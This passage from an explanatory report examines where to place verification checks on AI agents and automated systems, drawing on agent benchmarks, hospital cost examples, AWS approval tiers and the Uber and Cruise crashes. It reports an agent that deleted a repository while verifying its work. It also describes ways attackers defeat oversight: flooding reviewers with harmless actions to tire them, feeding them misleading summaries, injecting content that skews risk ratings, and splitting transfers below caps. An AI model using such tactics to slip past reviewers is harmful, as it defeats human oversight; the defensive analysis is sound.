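Only 52 per cent of the solutions that passed the agent's own check were correct, so a pass was weak evidence of success. This figure depends heavily on how often the first attempt is right. If nine in ten first attempts had been correct, about 95 per cent of passed solutions would have been correct at the same detection rates. To judge how far to trust an agent's "all tests passed", developers therefore need to know how often the agent gets that kind of task wrong, as well as how often its check catches the errors.

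Self-checking was still worthwhile, since accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. For an action that cannot be undone, the low repair rate would matter less than the 39 per cent of wrong solutions that went undetected, because an agent that has found an error can refrain from acting. An agent that has misunderstood the task will often write tests that contain the same misunderstanding, and it may carry on despite contrary evidence, as in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

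### Critics that start from the task or from the agent's claims

A separate model can review the work instead. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that built Who&When) compared 17 ways of organizing verification. The study used seven coding models on 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and a similar number from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In four of the designs, a cheaper model that had taken no part in the work acted as critic. It could run its own tests but not change anything, and it sent its findings back to the agent for revision.

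Critics raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench. The best design that made agents recheck their own finished work gained 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench. Critics also cost less than the designs that rejected the agent's work and told it to continue, which cost at least about 1.5 times as much as using no verification. On one task, the agent had tested its own search pattern and declared success. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the network address, a case the agent had not considered, and the pattern failed.

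Two of the four critic designs were task-first, meaning they took their tests from the task requirements alone, while the other two were claim-guided and also used the agent's assumptions and claims. One design of each kind received only the agent's changes, and the other received the full log of the agent's work. If priming affected models as it seems to affect nurses, the task-first critics should have done better.

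| Benchmark and material for the critic | Claim-guided: gain (final accuracy) | Task-first: gain (final accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, changes only | +5.9 points (62.7%) | +6.9 points (62.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench, full log | +8.4 points (63.5%) | +9.5 points (64.6%) |
| SWE-bench, changes only | +5.1 points (76.0%) | +6.6 points (77.5%) |
| SWE-bench, full log | +6.1 points (77.0%) | +3.9 points (74.9%) |

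Task-first critics had the larger gain in three of the four comparisons. In the first row, however, Zhang and colleagues measured the two gains from different baselines (56.8 and 55.1 per cent), and the claim-guided critic ended with the higher accuracy. Each type of critic had the higher final accuracy in two comparisons, with differences of about one or two points, so the study provides little support for withholding an agent's claims from its critic. All the critics could run their own tests, which may have kept them from relying too much on the agent's claims.

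Adding critics helped less than it would have if they had been independent. On Terminal-Bench, one claim-guided critic raised accuracy from 56.8 to 62.7 per cent, equivalent to correcting about 14 per cent of the failures. Four critics raised accuracy by 9 points, but the gain would have been about 19 points if each had independently had the same chance of correcting a failure. All four were the same model, so they probably missed many of the same errors, although some tasks may also have been too hard for the agent to repair whatever the critics found.

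Verification can also do damage. One agent that was told to verify its work deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. This removed a component that the task required, and the agent failed a task it had passed without the instructions. Another agent left test content on the branches it was supposed to deliver. A checker with read-only access could not cause either kind of accident. If a checker has to run tests, it should run them on a copy.

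A task-first critic also has no reason to test for a requirement that the task description leaves out. A critic confined to a test environment cannot check facts outside it, such as whether a supplier has already packed an order. All these experiments measured the quality of finished work that the agent could still revise, so they do not establish how often a critic would stop a wrong payment or pump start before it happened.

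### A legal duty to check twice

The European Union's AI Act requires a double check for one use of AI, remote biometric identification (Article 14(5)), such as comparing faces from a camera with a database. An organization using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The law makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

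The article directly addresses two of the five dimensions by requiring that the check happen before the action and that the reviewers have authority. The word "separately" rules out a joint review, but the article does not specify what information each reviewer should have. If both see the same pair of photographs next to the system's confidence score, the system has primed both of them.

Face recognition also creates a common cause of error that putting reviewers in separate rooms would not remove. The software picks out people who resemble the person it is looking for, so its false matches will tend to convince human reviewers too. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of false matches independently, 1 per cent will get past both. That rises to 10 per cent if the same resemblance misleads both of them every time, because the second reviewer then catches nothing that the first missed. A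 reviewer who looks for a different kind of evidence, such as whether the person was in another city that day, would be less likely to repeat the mistake.

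## Deciding where the checks go

A check with a high catch rate can still be a waste of effort if the errors it catches do little harm. Every check takes time or money whether or not it finds anything, and its false stops block correct actions. A designer should therefore check an action when

error rate × catch rate × severity > cost of the check + false-stop rate × cost of a false stop.

The left side is the harm the check prevents each time the system takes the action. The right side is slightly too high because only correct actions can be stopped wrongly, but the difference hardly matters at error rates of a few per cent. Both sides must use the same units, so somebody has to decide how many miscounted deliveries (the unit of harm in the hospital example) a clinician's time is worth.

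Suppose the hospital can choose between two checks, again with invented figures. A clinician's check has a catch rate of 60 per cent, takes 0.3 units of time and blocks 5 per cent of correct actions, with a loss of 2 units for each one blocked. Its total loss is 0.3 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.4 units. An automatic rule has a catch rate of 50 per cent, takes 0.01 units to run and blocks 3 per cent of correct actions, with the same loss for each, so its total loss is 0.01 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.07 units.

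| Action | Expected harm | Harm prevented by the clinician (cost 0.4) | Harm prevented by the automatic rule (cost 0.07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: record a delivery | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.025 |
| B: order drugs | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| C: record a weight | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| D: fill a syringe | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| E: start the pump | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |

The clinician's check is worthwhile only for E, where it prevents 3 units of harm and adds a burden of 0.4 units. The automatic rule is worthwhile for both D and E. False stops account for 0.06 of the rule's 0.07 units of burden, and a rule with the same catch rate and no false stops would be worthwhile for all five actions.

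The hospital could use both checks on E. If the clinician's misses are independent of the rule's, the clinician prevents another 1.5 of the 2.5 units that the rule leaves. But if the clinician catches the same errors as the rule and only a further tenth of the total, the gain is 0.5 units, barely more than the clinician's check costs.

The result for E also depends on how much a false stop harms the patient. The figure of 2 units represents a minor delay. The clinician's check would still be worthwhile at 50 units but not at 60, and a false stop could conceivably do that much harm to a patient who needs the drug within minutes. The hospital may therefore need a faster check for emergencies.

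Checking becomes less worthwhile as the system improves. The clinician's check on E is worth doing until the error rate falls below about 1 in 7,500 (0.4 ÷ (0.6 × 5,000)), and the automatic rule is worth keeping until the rate falls below about 1 in 36,000. By the rule of three, the hospital would need about 22,500 pump starts without a system error to show that the rate is below 1 in 7,500, which would take about three years at 20 starts a day.

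### When harm is uncertain or reviewers are scarce

For E, the clinician's check is worth doing if a wrong start does more than about 670 units of harm. The estimate is 5,000, so even a large error in it would not change the decision. A smaller error could change the decision for D, where the check would be worth doing if a wrong syringe did more than 67 units of harm, and the estimate is 50.

Suppose the team thinks a wrong syringe probably does 20 units of harm, but that there is a one in ten chance it does 620. The average is then 80 units, so the check prevents 0.48 units of harm and is worth doing. A team that used only the most likely figure would calculate that the check prevents 0.12 units and reject it. The rule requires the average over everything the team thinks possible, and a small chance of very serious harm can account for most of that average.

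Limited reviewing time also affects the calculation because reviewing one action can make a person worse at reviewing the next. Suppose the system fills one syringe for each pump start, and the clinician's catch rate drops from 60 to 50 per cent when checking both. The clinician would then prevent 2.5 units of harm on E and 0.25 on D, a total of 2.75. Checking E alone would take half as many checks and prevent 3.

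Turan (2026) simulated this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews. After that, its reliability fell by two percentage points with each review until it reached 20 per cent. When the software sent every action to this reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions, that share fell to 42 per cent, including the dangerous actions that ran without review.

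The simulation shows what would follow if reviewers tired in this way, but Turan did not measure any real reviewers. A simulated reviewer who never rests becomes nearly useless for the second half of a long list, so the result largely follows from the assumptions. Most of the test cases were also hard, which explains why so much danger got through in every condition. The direction of the effect is plausible, but a hospital would have to measure its own staff to find the best number of checks.

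An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, software that escalated 88 per cent of routine actions let the malicious action through 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless ones. With software that escalated 26 per cent, the reviewer did not tire until there had been about 100 harmless actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect some attacks to be designed to tire reviewers and others to give them harmless-looking summaries.

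False alarms use up reviewing time too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false-positive rate of 1 per cent produces 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking the review load for each person and each level of risk against a fixed capacity. When the load reaches that capacity, the designer should drop the checks that prevent the least harm per minute of reviewing time, even if those checks would be worth running with unlimited staff.

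### Scheduling checks to save time

The checking rule applies to each action separately. But in a long task, an early error can also waste all the work that follows it, so the timing of checks matters even when nobody gets hurt. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that places checks to minimize the time a user spends getting a task done correctly.

The researchers started by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most participants followed the same cycle. They checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the agent's steps in order until they found the first wrong one. They then told the agent what to do instead, and it redid that step and everything after it.

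In the model, state i is the point after step i, and the user has just confirmed that state i is correct. If the next confirmation is at state j, the expected time from state i to the end of the task is

T[i, j] = C(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [D(i, m) + K(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)],

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, and

- C(j) is the time the user needs to confirm state j.
- P(i, j) is the probability that every step from i + 1 to j succeeds, found by multiplying their success rates.
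- F(m) is the probability that the first error is at step m, which requires every step from i + 1 to m − 1 to succeed and step m to fail.
- D(i, m) is the time the user needs to inspect steps i + 1 to m one by one.
- K(m) is the time the user needs to explain the correction.
- R(m, j) is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j.
- V(j) is the expected remaining time from state j if the user makes the best choice of later confirmations. After the last step it is zero.

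The first term is the time spent checking. The second covers the case where everything is right and the agent continues from j. The sum covers the cases where something went wrong. Confirming more often adds checking time but leaves fewer steps to inspect and redo after an error.

Each V depends on later values of V, so Zhou and colleagues work backwards with dynamic programming, which solves the smallest remaining problem first and reuses the answer. Their example has five steps with success rates of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 per cent. Confirming a state, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. They leave out K because the user has to explain every correction whatever the schedule.

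From state 4, the only option is to confirm at state 5. The expected time is V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), or about 1.53 units. From state 3, the user can go straight to state 5, which takes about 2.39 units, or stop at state 4 first, which takes about 2.96. Going straight to state 5 is faster, so the solver records it as the next confirmation after state 3. It then works back through state 2 to the start.

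Starting from state 1, the published solution places confirmations at states 2, 3 and 5. The choice of state 3 after state 2 is hard to reproduce. Worked by hand, the printed formula gives about 3.22 units for going from state 2 straight to the end and about 3.67 for stopping at state 3. The higher figure for stopping makes sense, because the stop adds a full unit to protect against the failure of a step that succeeds nine times in ten. The program may include a detail that the formula leaves out, so the example is better for illustrating the method than for confirming the exact schedule.

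Zhou and colleagues then tested the approach on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with the model's schedule and once with a single confirmation at the end. The schedule cut the average time by 13.54 per cent, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 participants (81 per cent) preferred it. It cut the time by about 29 per cent when the error came early and about 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5 per cent slower when the error came late.

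Every run in this comparison contained a planted error, so the 13.54 per cent saving applies only to runs that go wrong. At the success rates the study assumed, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra confirmations can only slow those down. The model also assumes that users always recognize a wrong state when they look at it. But in 5 of the 40 trials with commercial agents, participants failed to identify an error.

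### Harm that redoing cannot repair

The model's more basic limit is that it treats an error as lost time. That is reasonable for a shopping cart, where the agent can take out the wrong item and add the right one. But if the hospital system starts the pump with the wrong drug, restarting it with the right one does not undo the harm.

High reliability then leads to the wrong schedule. When Zhou and colleagues varied the success rate in a 16-step task, the model placed confirmations at nearly every step for rates of 70 per cent or below, but only one, at the end, for 99 per cent. The pump command succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, so with similar settings the model would place the confirmation after the drug had entered the patient. Under the checking rule, only action E justifies a clinician's time.

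Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time, and suggest that it also count the money, emotional strain and risk involved in redoing a step. This would help where an earlier error makes a later step dangerous, because the model would then place a confirmation between them. It would not help if the error occurred in the dangerous step itself, because the user inspects each state after the agent has produced it. To catch that error, a designer would have to split E into preparing the command and sending it, and put a check between the two.

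They also suggest a better remedy, which is to require checkpoints for high-stakes actions whatever the system's estimated accuracy. The designer can first place checkpoints before E and similar actions, then use the time-saving schedule for the rest of the task.

### Four policies and the best case for each

*Beyond Fluency* (2026), a position paper by Sinha, Das and other engineers at Google, argues for checking every step because a small early error can spoil everything after it while the agent's explanations stay fluent. A reader of the final answer may therefore miss the error. The paper proposes a gate at every step but reports no measurements. A planning gate would test whether the agent's tools and budget allow what it intends to do, a reasoning gate would discard reasoning that makes too little progress, and an execution gate would try the action in a simulation first.

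Their case is strongest for checks that cost almost nothing and rarely block correct actions. In the hospital, a rule that costs 0.01 units and never causes false stops is worth using for A even at a catch rate of 20 per cent. In Althoubi's experiment, for example, two tests of shell commands produced no false stops, and an agent could run both on every command. The argument does not extend to human reviewers, whose time is far more useful on pump starts than on delivery records.

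Checking by severity and reversibility has the advantage that a designer can decide on the checks before anyone knows the error rates. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends this policy to its customers. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into three tiers:

- Autonomous: low-risk, reversible actions go ahead without review.
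- Notify: medium-risk actions go ahead, and an operator is aware of them.
- Approve: high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval.

Software at the gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tiers, so the agent cannot act before getting any required approval. An automatic filter blocks actions that break fixed policies before they reach a reviewer. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system applies a safe default. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* says this default is typically to block the action, which would be dangerous for a patient waiting for the drug. It also warns against relying on a language model alone to set the tier if the model reads the same untrusted content as the agent, because an attacker could use that content to make the model rate a dangerous request as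 low-risk.

One of the two AWS pages lets low-risk, reversible actions run without review, while the other suggests one reviewer's approval for low-risk writes. The difference matters for A, because a clinician's approval would cost 0.4 units and prevent 0.03. AWS also lets a reviewer approve a routine pattern once, if the approval is revocable and limited to a specific command or resource.

Sorting actions into tiers doesn't necessarily reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks and counted how many approval requests different policies would have produced. Their reversibility classes, combined with a rule for agents that had already read data, produced 1,904 requests, or about 1.57 per run. Requiring approval before any write produced 1,895. In runs with attacks, the classes covered the harmful action in all 29 cases where the analysts could identify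 it, compared with 18 for the write rule. But the 11 extra cases all depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

Reviewers may also disagree about which tier an action belongs in. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. These reviewers were simulated, but real colleagues sorting the same actions could easily differ by similar amounts.

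A third policy is to check when the system seems uncertain. This can find risky cases within a class of actions that looks safe on average. Suppose one syringe fill in ten involves a blurred label, and the system gets 5.5 per cent of these wrong but only 0.5 per cent of the others. The overall error rate is still 1 per cent. A clinician's check on a fill with a blurred label prevents 1.65 units of harm and is well worth making, while a check on any other fill prevents only 0.15 units and is not.

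*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this policy on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. A small language model scores each action a coding agent proposes. If the score is high, the agent takes the action; otherwise, it proposes alternatives and the small model picks the best.

| Agent and policy | Problems solved | Steps verified | Cost relative to no verification |
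|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, no verification | 75.47% | 0% | 1.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, agent verifies every step itself | 75.27% | 100% | 3.35 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, selective | 77.20% | 3.43% | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no verification | 72.60% | 0% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agent verifies every step itself | 72.67% | 100% | 3.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, selective | 74.27% | 3.59% | 1.13 |

The gains of under two percentage points are small relative to the variation between runs, which was about one point for several of these figures. But all four versions of the selective method beat no verification on both agents, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The saving over verifying every step is much clearer, although Zou and colleagues count the small model as free.

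More verification sometimes led to worse results. On a subset of 202 problems, one version of the small model solved 72.28 per cent when it verified 0.47 per cent of steps, but 67.16 per cent when it verified all of them. Zou and colleagues suggest that this version had learned to compare very different actions, whereas an agent's own alternatives often differ only slightly. A check that replaces good actions with worse ones causes harm similar to that of a false stop.

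These experiments measured solved problems rather than harm, and a low score meant only that an action seemed unlikely to help with the task. Uncertainty also fails as a signal when the system is confidently wrong. For example, a system that reads a weight in pounds as kilograms will calculate the wrong dose and show no uncertainty about it. Even a well-founded confidence of 99.9 per cent would not justify skipping the check on E, because that check is worth doing at any error rate above about 1 in 7,500. Designers should therefore be able to add checks when a system is uncertain, but not remove a mandatory check because it is confident. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has proposed that people review only actions that are uncertain or have a high impact, which follows the same logic if either condition is enough to trigger a review.

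The remaining policy is to let the system act freely and review its actions afterwards. This suits A very well because the system doesn't have to wait, staff can compare the whole day's records with the shelves at once, and a physical count is better evidence than a proposed entry. Reviewing a random sample also gives the hospital an estimate of the error rate, which it needs for the checking rule.

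Reviewing an action afterwards works only if someone finds the error while it can still be repaired. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a group of purchasing agents with a circuit breaker that stopped them all once their losses reached a limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker detected them immediately, but at 2.2 times when detection was delayed by 50 time steps, because the agents kept buying in the meantime.

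A hospital can combine policies. It can check every action in ways that use almost no resources, put a mandatory checkpoint before E, send unusual syringe fills to a clinician and review the stock records every evening.

### Checking where errors enter or where they take effect

Errors in agents' runs tend to enter early, which seems to favour early checks. Catching an error at once reduces wasted work, as the 29 per cent saving in Zhou and colleagues' study shows. An early check can also protect several later actions. If the hospital uses one recorded weight to calculate 30 doses, correcting it at the start prevents 30 wrong calculations.

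An error can enter an autonomous system in many places, and most errors never lead to serious harm. Errors can take effect in far fewer places, which a designer can list in advance. A check at the point of execution can also catch an error from any source, including one that entered after an earlier check.

Zhai and colleagues point out that developers can always delete a false belief from an agent's context, even when they cannot reverse the actions based on it. Until the agent acts on a false belief, the mistake has wasted only time and computing. A check immediately before execution can therefore catch nearly every mistake before it causes harm.

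Zou and colleagues found that verifying only the closing phase of an agent's run worked about as well as verifying only the exploration phase, with about a tenth of the checking. With closing-phase checks on 4 per cent of steps, the agent solved 76.6 per cent of the problems. With exploration-phase checks on 41 per cent of steps, it solved 76.0 per cent. Each score comes from a single run of the benchmark, so the difference between them means little.

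For serious harm, the check should go where the action takes effect, but it must also cover the evidence behind the action. In the hospital example, suppose each pump start depends on one weight entry and one syringe fill, which together carry 0.6 units of expected harm, while the pump command carries 5. A clinician who examines only the command prevents 3 units. One who also weighs the child and checks the syringe prevents about 3.36, if the catch rate is the same for all three. Checking the evidence is therefore worth up to 0.36 units of extra time, whereas separate clinician's checks at C and D would take 0.8 units of time to prevent the same harm.

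*OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a proposal for controlling groups of agents, applies the same idea to software. The check should consider the action's target and content, the session's history and the source of the information, because one agent's outgoing message may contain confidential data that another agent read earlier. AWS likewise warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action, and recommends showing them the data sources, the agent's reasoning and the possible consequences.

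But the agent's reasoning can sway the reviewer, so the reviewer should see the original evidence first. For E, the nurse would see the scales and the prescription before seeing the dose the system calculated.

Sometimes the evidence needed for a check no longer exists when the action takes effect. Many injectable drugs are clear liquids, so a nurse can't tell by looking at a full syringe whether it contains the right one. The hospital needs to capture that evidence at D, for instance with a scanner that reads the vial's label and sends the result to the pump's software without going through the system. Designers should also add an early check when one record affects many later actions or when finding an error late would mean redoing a lot of work. These early checks don't replace the check before execution.

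### Many small actions that add up

Many actions can each stay below a per-action threshold and still do great harm together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation has 50 purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that can tolerate a loss of $250,000 in a day. A supplier's price alert gives all the agents a reason to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, but the total loss exceeded the limit in all 300 simulated runs and averaged 2.4 times the limit. With ten agents the company stayed within its limit, and with a thousand the loss was 48 times the limit.

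An attacker can create the same problem on purpose. In another test, an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into orders below the cap, and the checks on individual orders let the full amount through.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's remedy is a shared running total, which they call an irreversibility budget. Before each order, software outside the agents' control estimates how much of the money the company could not recover, cautiously assuming 52 per cent of the order's value. It adds this to the total and refuses the order if the total would exceed the limit. With this check, the agents stayed within the limit in every run, averaging about 0.48 times the limit, and the attacker could move only $459,000. However, the company lost business, because the budget allowed ordinary purchases but only 14 per cent of those prompted by the alert.

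The budget works only if the estimates are good. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that losses could still exceed the limit if somebody mislabelled an order as refundable, or if many orders lost money for the same reason and the estimates treated them as unrelated. Setting reliable estimates is an open problem. All of these results also come from a simulation in which Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose the recovery rates.

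*G-CARB* (2026) proves that a system can meet a limit on average harm per action even though a large share of its runs end in harm. If the limit is 1 per cent, a run of 99 harmless actions followed by one disaster passes, because only 1 per cent of its actions were harmful. Extra harmless actions before the disaster would make the run appear even safer. *G-CARB* therefore measures whether any harm has occurred in the run so far.

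For the hospital, the right response depends on how the small harms combine. The harms from wrong drug orders mostly just add together. Fifty orders have a total expected harm of 5 units, and checking each one separately would cost 20 units and prevent 3 units of harm. A clinician who reviewed all fifty on one page might catch the same share of errors, and the review would be worthwhile if it cost less than 3 units in total. The clinician could also notice patterns across orders, such as the same drug ordered from three suppliers.

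Doses can combine more dangerously, since a pump may give ten small doses that are each safe alone but fatal together. Reviewing single doses more carefully will not reveal this, so the pump's software has to keep a running total for each patient over a suitable period, such as 24 hours, and hold the next dose for a check when it would take the total past the safe limit.

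## Robots and automated vehicles

Robots and automated vehicles often move too fast for a person to check each action first. A nurse can spend a minute checking a pump command because the pump stays off until she approves it, but a car at 45 mph covers 20 metres every second, and a robot arm can injure somebody within milliseconds of touching them. Returning a robot to its starting position also doesn't undo an injury it has caused.

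Not acting can also be dangerous. In the hospital, refusing an action usually leaves things as they were, but a car whose software refuses to brake keeps driving. A drone that loses its signal underground cannot just wait for instructions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a mine-inspection drone whose engineers worked on a function that makes it retrace its path and land when the signal is lost. Designers of moving machines therefore have to decide which actions need permission and what the machine does while it waits.

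### Tempe, 2018: a pause before braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

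| Time before impact | Speed | How the system classified her | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | About 45 mph | Vehicle or unknown object, alternately | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
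| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; began to suppress braking |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It also did not account for the possibility that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk.

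Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the car's automated driving system suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the system could still avoid a collision within its limits after that second, it braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

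The pause took up one of the last 1.2 seconds, but it was not the only obstacle. Based on the NTSB's speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the pause began. That distance allows rough estimates that ignore her movement and any delay in the brakes.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate, within Uber's limits at the time | 35 mph |
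| Immediate, with the faster build-up that Uber later allowed (20 m/s³) | 23 mph |
| Immediate, as hard as the car could brake on that road (0.92 g) | The car stops just short of her |

Removing the pause alone would have made little difference, because the brakes took 1.4 seconds to reach full force under the original limits. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and changed the limits.

The critical event was the pedestrian's entry into the lane of a car still travelling at about 44 mph. If the decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the crash, it came earlier, when the system began to treat a moving person as a new, stationary object 5.2 seconds before impact. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, which recognized her 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Although Uber ran the simulation itself,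 the software avoided the collision with a large margin.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and oversight among the contributing factors. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. She was also the last party able to act, and people searching for the final failure usually find it there.

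The operator was unlikely to remain a reliable check on the system. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people get worse at noticing a machine's failures as those failures get rarer. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and it rarely reviewed the video from the cameras pointed at operators. The system paused for one second to give her time to take over but did not alert her when the pause began, so the pause was useful only if she had already seen the danger.

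The car already had a better check, Volvo's emergency braking system, which used its own radar and camera, applied its own rules and could brake without anyone's approval. Uber switched it off in autonomous mode because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the system's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the actual car was travelling at about 43 mph, the maximum speed at which Volvo said the system worked for pedestrians. However, when a British research centre repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, the same model of car either avoided it or slowed down significantly.

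Uber's system paused for a check before braking, although driving on was more dangerous. Needless hard braking also carries a risk, because the car may be hit from behind. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 incidents recorded before the crash, although the NTSB does not say how many involved needless braking. But a rear-end bump is far less harmful than hitting a pedestrian at 39 mph. After removing the pause, Uber reported no increase in false hard braking in tests at up to 25 mph.

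### San Francisco, 2023: a manoeuvre meant to be safe

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The main accounts of this accident come from a law firm and an engineering firm, not a government body. The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, investigated for Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The report mainly covers what Cruise told regulators and leaves the safety of Cruise's vehicles for others to assess. The engineering firm, Exponent, analysed the technical causes. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the two accounts into a single timeline and advises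 readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

According to Koopman, the taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the pedestrian and started moving again 0.05 seconds later. Its collision detector had misclassified the impact as one from the side. She was too close to the car for its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to detect her properly, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The taxi reached 7.7 mph and came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. It stopped because the software had detected a slipping wheel, not a person underneath. Without that detection, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

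The critical event for the collision, unlike the dragging, was the Nissan's impact, which put the pedestrian in the taxi's lane. Exponent found that the taxi could have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, but it did not brake hard until after it had hit her. A faster automatic brake is the check that would have helped, because no human reviewer could have responded in time.

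In the dragging, the critical event and the decisive step were both the taxi moving off with a person underneath. The error began slightly earlier, when the detector misread the impact. The taxi was carrying out what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the name does not guarantee that the risk is minimal. Pulling over would also have gained little, since the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, an error in the taxi's location estimate kept it from recognizing this.

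Cruise's taxi should have required a check between stopping and moving again. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and could see and hear what had happened. If the taxi had waited for them, they would have had a good chance of keeping it still. Koopman recommends such a wait, and says that a car should not move until the location of every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath, is certain.

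Requiring independent verification before a robotaxi moves after a collision would cause few delays, because collisions are rare. Stopped robotaxis do block streets. Cruise's cars had already held up traffic and emergency vehicles, and Koopman suspects that criticism of those incidents influenced the design. The rule should therefore cover only "moving after contact with an unidentified object", because applying it to every attempt to pull over would leave many more cars in traffic. It would also need an exception for a taxi that has stopped on a railway crossing or caught fire.

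Remote staff would also need the right evidence. The taxi's first clip lasted three seconds and showed only the collision, and a later 14-second clip left out the dragging. A reviewer who saw only clips like these might have allowed the taxi to move. The side camera's live view would have been much more useful. If no camera could see under the car, someone at the scene would have to look.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. NHTSA records the defect as software that could make a car try to pull over after a collision when it should stay where it was.

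### How safety standards grade a hazard

Engineers can use ISO 13849, an international standard for the safety of machinery, to decide how much protection a movement needs before an accident happens. The standard includes a decision tree called a risk graph, in which the designer answers three questions about a hazard. Would the injury be slight and normally reversible, or serious, meaning irreversible or fatal? Are people exposed to the hazard rarely and briefly, or often and for long periods? Could they avoid the harm once the hazard appears? The answers determine the required performance level, from a to e.

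| Exposure and chance of avoiding harm | Slight injury | Serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| Rare exposure, avoidable | a | c |
| Rare exposure, hardly avoidable | b | d |
| Frequent exposure, avoidable | b | d |
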